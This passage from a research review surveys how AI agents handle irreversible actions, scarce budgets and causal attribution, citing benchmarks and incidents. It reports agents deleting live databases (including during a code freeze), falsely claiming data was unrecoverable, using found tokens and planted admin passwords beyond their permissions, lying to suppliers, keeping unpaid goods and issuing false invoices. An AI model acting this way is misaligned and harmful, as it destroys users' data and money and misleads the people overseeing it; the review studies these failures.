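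He suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. If so, irreversible tasks should narrow the gap between them, because being unable to fix mistakes would hurt people's performance more. But mixing people of different ability would produce the same curve, because the most able people would complete most of the longest tasks.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

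Zhao shows that the time-horizon curve, however precisely METR measures it, can't support the conclusion that an agent becomes safer as it goes on. That conclusion would justify checking an agent's early steps closely and its later steps less closely during irreversible work.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes, the rest have one of 4 hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. The agent will succeed on 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, 45% success at one hour would mean about 20% at two hours (0.45 squared). The overall hazard seems to fall with length only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

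Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate these explanations. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. It became popular through τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which customer-service agents change orders and bookings in a company's records. Researchers estimate pass^k by running a task more than k times and calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in five of six runs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 67%.

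An agent that succeeds half the time overall could have a pass^4 (the chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts) of 6% if every task is a coin toss, or 50% if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. METR's agents are in between. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, while about 60% would have been expected if the runs were independent. Another analysis Zhao cites found that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, the factor would be 4, because four attempts at a task would be as risky as one attempt at a task four times as long.

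So failures are partly predictable, which is useful when an action is irreversible. Someone could have the agent rehearse on a copy of the system and let it work on the original only if every rehearsal succeeds. But showing high reliability this way is slow. After six successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

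Zhao also used the repeated runs to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls. In METR's original data, the results for all five of the strongest models suggested that the hazard doesn't fall and probably rises. In the newer data, this evidence disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. The estimates also assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a rising hazard could just mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time.

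Ord's original inference, that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, therefore needs better evidence than the shape of the curve. The most direct approach is to vary the length of one task, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did in 10,664 runs. In 28 of its 36 combinations of model and type of task, success fell by roughly the same proportion with each added step, as it would if agents made errors at a constant rate and didn't repair them. In the other eight, success fell more abruptly, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length. The type of task affected the decline almost as much as the choice of model did.

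### How often do agents take destructive actions?

These models treat all errors alike, but other experiments look for actions that do damage. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 AI models 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects, where commands had real and lasting effects on the files. It scored what the agent did to the project, using lists of dangerous commands and general rules against harm such as destructive changes to files. Another AI model looked for harm that the rules had missed.

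In 186 of the tasks, nobody is attacking the agent. The request is reasonable and can be carried out safely, but there is also a risky shortcut, such as resetting an entire database instead of changing only the part that needs it. The models did something harmful 68.3% of the time, excluding runs in which the agent made no progress or refused without good reason. The rates for the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were 60.2% and 60.6%.

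The models did even worse on 241 tasks in which the project contained a warning, such as a note in the documentation or a setting showing that a database was the live one. They caused harm 82.5% of the time. An agent that looked around first and heeded the warning would have stopped or found a safer way.

Nearly half of all harmful runs came from misunderstanding the task. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the highest rates of recognising that an action was dangerous after taking it, at 9.0% and 7.4% of their harmful runs. Late recognition is useful mainly when the agent can still undo the damage.

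Hu and colleagues built every task around a hazard, so these rates don't measure the chance that an agent will wreck an ordinary project. The rates also include any unsafe action, even ones that are easy to reverse, such as giving too many people access to a file. And because the study compared models only with each other, it is unclear how many human programmers would have taken the same shortcuts.

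Checking before acting doesn't always prevent harm, because an agent may recognise a danger and still go ahead. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake, in 365 tasks. In its main example, the agent checks and finds that there is no replacement for a website's security certificate. It removes the current one from the site's settings even though it recognises that this will disable secure connections.

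### What decides whether the damage is permanent?

The same mistake can be trivial on one system and disastrous on another. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured this by giving six small open-weight models routine jobs on nine database systems, in 9,468 runs. The jobs contained hazards the models weren't warned about. For example, one job was to clean up the test data on a system where it was easy to affect live data by accident. After each mistake, the researchers tried to recover the data with whatever the system kept by default.

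Agents caused no permanent loss of protected data in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. On MySQL and SQLite, they caused permanent losses in 15% of trials. Loss rates varied about as much between models, from 3.0% for the best to 16.8% for the worst. The MySQL figure is partly an artefact, because Kaya and colleagues had cleared a log that an ordinary installation might have used to rebuild the data.

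An agent can easily reach a dead end by mistake. Valkey, another of the databases, connects users to database number 0 unless they choose another, and in this experiment number 0 held the live data. In 23 of the 57 trials with losses on Valkey, the agent gave a command meant to empty the test database and emptied the live one instead. It would have avoided this by checking which database it was connected to.

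In more than half of the trials with permanent losses, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table. The backup was stored beside the live data, and agents deleted it when asked to tidy up or free some space. Nothing was broken afterwards, so a test that only checked whether the shop still worked would have passed, and the harm would appear only when a later mistake made the backup necessary.

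Kaya and colleagues used models far smaller than the best ones, so the loss rates are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform. The differences between databases are more likely to hold for leading models, because they depend on what the software keeps after a command, not on which agent gave it.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which also hosts the applications its agent builds. According to Kaya and colleagues' summary, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change anything. The agent deleted the live database anyway. It then told him the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback function restored it.

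The agent was wrong that the deletion was irreversible. That error could itself have caused harm, because someone who believes data is gone may stop looking for it or overwrite what is left.

A case from February 2026 is much better documented. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a second website. Grigorev (2026) describes what happened almost hour by hour in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

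Both sites used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud services. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform, the tool found no record of the existing services and began to create new ones. Grigorev noticed the long list of services being created, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

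The agent began identifying the duplicates and deleting them one by one. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of services. The agent unpacked the old file and replaced the current one with it, so Terraform's list now included the live course platform. The agent then had trouble with the individual deletions and said it would use "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list, because this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and didn't stop it.

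The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion.

The agent had enough information to avoid this. It knew that it should delete only duplicates, it had already worked out which services those were, and it had replaced the file that determined what the command would delete. Terraform can also list what it is about to destroy and normally asks for confirmation, but the command ran with automatic approval. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the faulty setup on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates. But the live site was lost because the agent replaced the file and then deleted everything listed in it without checking it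 again.

Grigorev blames himself, and he did make several of the decisions that mattered. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save $5–10 a month.

Two months later, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a problem with its login details while working on a test system. Kaya and colleagues report that it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent deleted the volume with a single call, the hosting company Railway asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups.

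As Kaya and colleagues point out, the instructions failed to stop the agent in all three cases, and the data survived in a place the agent couldn't reach. But three incidents that made the news can't show how common such deletions are, or how often the data is never recovered.

### Making actions reversible

The most reliable protection is to make mistakes reversible. Kaya and colleagues tested this without any AI model by running 22 typical mistakes as scripts on four databases. Restoring from the minimum backup that each database's maker recommends undid every loss of protected data. On two of the databases, however, the restore didn't remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

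Backups need to be out of the agent's reach, and someone has to check that they work. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night his system restores the latest backup to a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. The system then shuts the database down so that he pays only for storage. He also pays Amazon about 10% more for faster support.

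Even a good backup can't restore what people entered after it was made. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the data at 11 p.m., that can mean losing 21 hours of work. A backup also can't take back a sent email or a payment.

Delaying deletion is an easier safeguard. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours when a customer deleted them through its website, but deleted them immediately when the request came from a program. An employee explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, less than two weeks before the PocketOS deletion became public. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs after the PocketOS deletion. Until then, an agent that had learned about deletion from how the website worked would have wrongly expected the same delay for its own requests.

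Another approach is to limit what the agent may do. Kaya and colleagues gave agents only the permissions that database makers recommend for ordinary applications, which mostly rule out deleting whole tables. This eliminated losses of original data on two databases but made almost no difference on four others, where the agent could still delete individual rows. Agents often need to delete rows to do their job. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents also found and used an administrator password that the researchers had planted, mostly after the database had refused a command.

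A dry run lists the effects of a command without carrying it out. It takes one extra step and would probably have saved Grigorev's database. But dry runs work only when software can predict the effects, so they can't show how customers will react to a letter.

Asking a person to confirm each irreversible step can help too. In the earlier example with ten irreversible steps out of 100, a reviewer who caught nine in ten errors at those steps would raise the success rate from 83% to 90%, with only ten interruptions. But someone has to know which steps are irreversible, and the reviewer has to understand what they are approving. Grigorev saw the agent's plan to run the destroy command and let it go ahead. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, which is safer but leaves him doing part of the work he had wanted to delegate.

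## How well do agents use resources that run out?

An agent can't recover a week of selling time or money spent on advertising the way it can restore a deleted database from a backup. An agent with a fixed supply of a resource must decide how much to use on finding out what works and how much on doing the job. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Agents seldom face it in ordinary tests, because one more query or test run uses up almost nothing.

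### Learning and acting from one budget

Suppose an agent must find a hidden whole number between 1 and 1,000 and may ask ten yes-or-no questions. If it guesses numbers one at a time, ten guesses cover 1% of the range. If it asks whether the number is above 500 and then keeps halving the remaining range, ten answers can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, so it always finds the number. A guess is a poor question because the answer is nearly always no, and a no rules out only one number.

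If the final answer uses one of the ten turns, the agent can ask only nine questions. Nine questions can distinguish 512 possibilities, so the agent succeeds about 51% of the time. If it wastes one question on something it could have worked out, its chance of success falls to 26%.

Often learning and acting use the same money. Suppose an agent needs 100 cans of drink, suppliers' prices are spread evenly between $1 and $2 a can, and each quote costs $4 to get. The lowest of n quotes averages 1 + 1/(n + 1) dollars, so the expected total is

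cost(n) = 100 × (1 + 1/(n + 1)) + 4n

One quote gives an expected total of $154, four give $136 and ten give $149, so the agent should get about four. For 1,000 cans it should get about 15, because a better price then applies to more cans. Information is therefore most useful at the start, when the agent can still use it to spend most of its budget, and has very little use at the end, so an agent can't explore well without knowing how much it has left.

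### Hidden functions

The "blackbox" and "symbolic regression" tasks, which Kwa and colleagues found unusually hard for their length, are of this kind. Because each query counts, much of the difficulty is choosing informative inputs to the hidden function. For example, if the function could be either x² or 2x, trying x = 2 wastes a query because both give 4. Trying x = 3 distinguishes them because x² gives 9 and 2x gives 6.

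Newer models are much better at some of these tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 showed on symbolic regression. They have also improved at exploring without instructions. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an agent in an unfamiliar, game-like environment where it has to discover even the goal by trial and error. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July 2026, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

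Benchmarks of realistic work rarely test the effect of scarce resources separately. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 tasks rebuilt from real users' sessions with an agent, but it groups limited resources with missing software in one test condition. An agent that fails in that condition may have failed because it lacked a program it needed.

### A year with a vending machine

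Simulated businesses test the use of money more directly. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had agents run a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run has a great many steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. In those runs, the agent would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or start a "meltdown" loop that had little to do with the business, and it rarely recovered.

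These collapses had no clear relation to when the agent filled its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Petersson concluded that running out of memory was probably not the cause.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later made it harder in *Vending-Bench 2*, using what it had learned from agents that ran real vending machines. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email and moves stock from storage to the machine. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Only the bank balance at the end counts, so an agent should sell its stock before the year is over.

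The scores below are averages over several runs, taken from Andon Labs and from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November. Andon Labs gives more detail on three of the models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column compares each score with the amount Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make, which is about $63,000 according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

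| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The human figure is a profit of $206 a day multiplied by 302 days, not the result of a person playing the simulation. A real person would also sometimes misjudge demand and fall for a dishonest supplier, so the true gap between people and agents is probably smaller than the table shows, though a person would have to play very badly to close it.

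Results still vary a lot between runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5, which is larger than Opus 5's lead over either of the next two models on the Andon Labs list at the time. The margin for GPT-5.6 Terra is only ±$373. With five or six runs per model, the order in the middle of the table is not very reliable.

The best models now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, and their performance no longer collapses partway through. They get good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. Weaker models can still lose nearly all their money. Grok 4.3 started with $500 and finished with an average of $35.

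Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth, seems to have lost money mainly through its buying. 新智元 reports that it missed out on wholesale prices by placing only small orders. It also reports that the model haggled weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. On a drink that costs $1 and sells for $2, paying 40% more cuts the profit from $1 to 60 cents. Small orders protect an agent with little cash, because a large order that doesn't sell could use up the money for the next one. But that risk shrinks as the balance grows, and an agent that keeps ordering as if it had only $500 leaves the rest of its money unused.

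Fable 5.2 also identified the task as a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a set price sensitivity, and it treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible tricks. Andon Labs thinks that reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score. Even so, the score may reflect how the model behaves when it identifies a task as a test more than how it would manage a real budget.

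The balance also includes money that agents made by lying. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Such tricks would presumably work less well on real suppliers, who can check invoices and stop selling to an agent that cheats. But an agent can do well without them. GPT-6 Astra did, and Andon Labs found that it never lied.

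### Three days with real money

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, agents invented and ran real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 for each business. The agents had bank accounts, a way to take payments and a web browser, but they had no human help and were not allowed to contact strangers to sell things (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

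All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, or 18% of their capital. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost the least, $89 on average, but made no sales. Claude's made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 on average, and Gemini's lost $256.

An agent that had spent nothing would have beaten all three under this ranking. An agent that pays for advertising learns which customers respond, but in 77 hours it has almost no time to earn the money back. The result is good evidence that current agents can't quickly build a profitable business from nothing, but we can't infer much from it about which of them spends money most wisely.

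Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours. They made no revenue and spent only about $360 of their combined $2,100 on transactions. Almost all of them slept for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

Another agent, Qwen 3.8, used up its reputation as an email sender, which can run out like money but has no balance showing how much is left. It sent so many unwanted emails that its email providers blocked it, and it lost its main way of reaching customers. It then sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices.

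### Where people overtake agents

RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, compares agents with human experts on the same time budget, which these business tests don't do. With two hours per task, the best agents then available scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick early progress and then gained little from extra time.

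METR (2026) later turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that budget and the person above it. METR's time horizon, by contrast, doesn't specify how much the agent or the person may spend on computing or how many queries they may make.

Suppose people can produce each 1% improvement for $2,500, while an agent finds a 1% improvement with its first $500 and no more after that. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, because people would need that much to produce the same 1%. A sensible manager would stop the agent at $500 and then pay people to continue, which saves $2,000.

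Even if an agent does better than a person with $500, running it twice wouldn't give twice the gain. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second run. People take longer over each apple but can reach more of the tree.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Six AI models started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments and its own tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

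To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants. They estimated that six of their improvements had taken 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record, then raised its estimates because they were lower than the contestants'. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

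The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with METR's estimate of about $250,000 for all the human work on the contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains were random variation and disappeared when METR ran their solutions again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, equivalent to one or two human contributions.

The figures depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

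| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost could easily be more than $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which would add nearly 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records. It also left out the work of researchers whose published ideas the contestants used. Including either would make the agents look better compared with humans.

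Other omissions make the agents look better than they are. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the remaining speedup came from brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. Developers may also have trained their models on this contest, which would inflate the results.

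The study tested agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much they help a researcher who uses them well. METR also expects its measure to work best where progress is steady and a program can score it. According to The Decoder, METR tested none of the stronger models available by late July, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The $3,300 figure therefore reflects what models could do in the first half of 2026, and later models may well do better.

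Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, or $7,000–9,000 for a run that spent the full $10,000. The two contestants each spent around $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records together. The contestants mostly tried ideas on a single GPU and used a full set of eight only for final tests. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings.

METR blames much of the agents' waste on its own set-up, which gave them 32 GPUs to use whenever they liked. That seems fair, since people with the same access might also think less carefully before each experiment. But experiments that used less compute would not have helped much, because the agents' progress had mostly levelled off. They needed better ideas, and one contestant said ideas were the bottleneck for humans too.

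### The agent's own tokens and memory

Running an agent also costs money, separate from what it spends in the task. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 in fees for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which makes 93% as much simulated money as Astra. These fees don't come out of the agent's simulated balance, but a real business would have to pay them. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents cost about $2,800 to run, nearly eight times what they spent on transactions.

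A test can make the two kinds of resource overlap. According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, agents pay $100 of simulated money for every million tokens they write under the benchmark's instructions. Long deliberation about the price of crisps therefore reduces the agent's profit.

Token costs don't seem to be what limits agents on software tasks. An analysis of METR's data by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that on the tasks agents solve, their cost relative to people's was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. But these tasks seldom involve scarce resources, so the result doesn't show that agents would be cheap on tasks where each experiment costs money.

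Space in the context window is harder to manage. On long tasks, the software around the model has to shorten or delete old text to make room, and the agent may then use its budget to look up things it already knew. Liu (2026) measured this in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, using planning tasks limited to 24 turns. When the software deleted old turns to shrink the context to a fifth of its size, GPT-5.5's look-ups rose from 21 to 64. It still completed 85% of tasks, compared with 80% without the deletions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

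GPT-5.5 must have made several look-ups at once to fit 64 into 24 turns, which is probably why it still had time to finish. If each look-up had taken a turn or cost a dollar, it would have run out of turns or money. A DeepSeek model completed significantly fewer tasks when the software cut the context to a tenth. In a second environment, where the agent could look around again, deleting old turns caused no surge in look-ups.

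### Do agents know what they have left?

There is more evidence of agents stopping too early than of agents overspending. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Of 32 failures by o1, 16 happened because the agent gave up too soon. For a GPT-4 model from 2023 the figure was 8 out of 31, while another 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. Only two of o1's failures were of that second kind. The newer model wasted less effort on things that didn't work, but it often stopped while it could still have tried something else. (The comparison is rough, because o1 solved more of the easy tasks and so failed on harder ones.)

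Agents still had this habit in 2026. In the NanoGPT study, METR's software had to prompt agents to keep going, because they often announced that they had finished without trying very hard. The businesses that were idle for most of their 72 hours, and Fable 5.2's small orders, may be other examples.

But an agent that leaves money unspent may know exactly how much it has left and have decided that more spending won't help. That might have been the right decision for GPT-6.2 Astra, since every business lost money. A direct test would give an agent the same task with different budgets, ask it at intervals how much remained, and check whether it explored more when it had more to spend. The studies described here don't do this.

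### Budgets, notes and handing over

The easiest remedy is to enforce a spending limit in software and show the agent how much remains. The limit reliably prevents overspending. With the remaining amount displayed, the agent doesn't need to remember every past purchase, which it can't do once the software has deleted the record of them. Neither measure helps the agent decide what to spend its budget on. METR's prompts got agents to use more of their money, but GPT-5.5 spent much of it on small variations of settings it had already tried.

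Developers can also give agents a rule for dividing their budget. METR told its agents to test ideas with a few training runs and to confirm only the promising ones with eight runs. This rule is sensible because confirming every idea would leave little money for new ones, but it didn't prevent GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 from mistaking random variation for progress.

The effect of planning tools is harder to assess. Andon Labs added better note-taking and reminders to Vending-Bench 2, which should help with forgotten orders and misread delivery dates. But it also made suppliers harder to deal with and changed the scoring, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Fable 5.2 had these tools, and 新智元 reports that it still had memory problems.

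Liu gives better evidence from an experiment that changed only what the agent could still read. When the software replaced old turns with a summary of the important facts, in the same amount of space as before, agents completed as many tasks as with the full record and avoided most of the extra look-ups. Putting the deleted facts back removed about half of the extra look-ups, while filling the space with irrelevant material increased them by 57%. So an agent on a tight budget should probably keep a short, accurate record of its stock, debts and past results always in view.

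METR suggests switching from the agent to a person once another dollar spent on the agent would buy no more improvement than a dollar spent on the person. This point comes before the expenditure horizon, because by then the agent has already spent money that would have bought more from a person. Applying the rule requires tracking how the agent's returns fall as it works. That is fairly easy in the NanoGPT contest, where a program times every version, but much harder in a shop, where an advertisement may take weeks to bring in customers and sales may rise for some other reason.

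## Can agents tell which results their own actions caused?

Agents usually identify a cause correctly when given the results of a well-designed experiment, but most design such experiments poorly. The best models of late 2026 are much better at designing them than the rest, though they rarely repair systems with two separate faults. People make similar mistakes. GPT-5 beat the average adult on one simple test of causal learning, and experienced programmers have been wrong about whether AI was speeding them up.

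### Comparing with what didn't happen

To attribute a result to an action, an agent has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the action. It never sees the second of these, so it needs a stand-in, such as an earlier period or a similar system that it left alone. The comparison then gives

observed difference = effect of the action + difference that would have existed anyway

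Suppose a server normally answers in 200 milliseconds, sometimes slows to 500, and always recovers by itself within an hour. An agent that restarts the server whenever it is slow will see response times fall by 300 milliseconds after each restart, even if restarting does nothing, because the server would have recovered anyway. If chance decides when the agent acts, differences that would have existed anyway average out to zero, which is why randomised experiments are useful.

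Random variation can mislead an agent, as in METR's example of ambiguous causation, the network of computers with occasional cascades of failures. Suppose a cascade starts in one hour out of 20, whatever the agent does. If the agent makes ten harmless changes and watches for an hour after each, there is a 40% chance of seeing at least one cascade. An agent that undoes its latest change whenever something breaks may therefore discard an improvement.

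Other causes, such as a surge in traffic, can act at the same time as an agent's change. Repeating the change doesn't separate their effects if the agent always makes it in the morning, when traffic is rising.

Delay makes the right suspect harder to find. A change that leaks a little memory may take two days to bring a computer down, and by then the agent may have made 30 other changes. The latest one looks guilty because it came just before the crash. (Training agents on long tasks involves a similar problem, called credit assignment.)

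Finally, measuring a system can change it, as in METR's logging example. Writing to a log takes time, so two processes that used to collide may no longer do so. The fault then disappears until the agent removes the logging.

### How many trials does a comparison need?

Suppose the agent has two procedures for recovering from a cascade. One works 60% of the time and the other 50%. The number of trials it needs for each is

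n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the procedures are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power). With 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials of each procedure. At one cascade every 20 hours, 770 trials would take 21 months.

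The number of trials an agent needs to tell which of two actions works better depends mostly on the difference between their success rates. Telling 70% from 50% takes about 90 trials of each action, and telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560.

An agent is more likely to try each procedure five times. The better one will then win only 50% of the time, tie 24% of the time and lose 26% of the time. If the two procedures are equally good, one will still appear better in three out of four such comparisons, and it will lead by at least two successes in a third of all comparisons.

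A significance test would prevent most of these false alarms. But with five trials each, it would detect the real improvement only about 2% of the time, so the agent would nearly always have to conclude that it doesn't know whether the change helped. An agent that keeps every change that scored higher will keep some useless ones, such as those behind the NanoGPT gains that disappeared when METR reran the solutions.

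### Finding the cause of a software failure

When an online service fails, engineers have to find the original fault, a task called root-cause analysis. A fault in one component spreads to others, so many measurements change at once and most of the changes are symptoms.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests this with 335 failures from three companies' software systems and over 68 GB of logs and measurements. In January 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the correct cause in 11.34% of cases. The best general-purpose agents now find the correct cause in about 45%. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.9% for GPT-5.5 and 46.1% for GLM-5.2, both running in OpenAI's Codex software. GPT-5.5 scored only 31.8% in the agent software Microsoft built for the benchmark, so better software around the model explains part of the progress. The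 comparison with 2025 is rough because the 2026 tests used only the most recent fifth of the failures, about 67 cases.

In one case, the agent correctly identified when a slowdown happened but blamed it on network errors, because their count had risen more than any other measurement. The agent didn't know what variation was normal on this system, where the error count was always erratic under heavy use. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container (an isolated unit of software). The processor's load had risen less than the error count, but its normal level was close to zero.

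A human engineer in the same paper made a similar mistake. During an incident at a large cloud company, database sessions dropped from 391 to 52, and the engineer blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The cause was a container whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer wrote down that session counts were unreliable, and six days later went straight to the faulty container in a similar incident.

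Agents also stop looking too soon. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the OpenRCA agent often fails to examine all the files and tends to pick the first anomaly it detects.

An agent that names the right cause may be partly guessing. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 500 failures that researchers had caused deliberately, which let them trace how each fault spread. On average, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptoms by a verified path in only 61.5%. They found the exact set of causes in 20.7%.

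Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) asks agents to find the causes of 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, using snapshots of each incident. An agent that misses any of the causes scores zero. Otherwise its score is the share of its answers that are real causes, so an agent that names the only real cause and one symptom scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026. By late November GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

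Longer investigations didn't bring higher scores at the May launch. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Agents that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their list of causes. But this compares different models, so it doesn't mean Gemini would have done better by stopping earlier.

ITBench-AA has no human score. Like OpenRCA, it gives the agent only a record of the past, so the agent can't restart a component to see whether the problem goes away.

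### When the agent can run experiments

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models simulated systems in which several variables might affect an outcome. The variables had meaningless names, so the models couldn't rely on general knowledge. Agents had to identify the variables that affected the outcome directly. They could use their budget on observations or on experiments, in which they set some of the variables themselves. An experiment used more of the budget than an observation.

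Suppose a shop's advertising increases sales only by bringing in more visitors. To discover this, an agent has to change the advertising while holding the number of visitors fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment.

In a test that separated reasoning from gathering evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given ready-made experimental results for 15 systems. It identified the exact set of direct causes in 14 of them when the experiments had held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when they hadn't. The model could run more experiments in both cases, so it seems to have often missed that the results were inadequate when the other variables weren't fixed. With only 15 systems, the gap could be partly due to chance.

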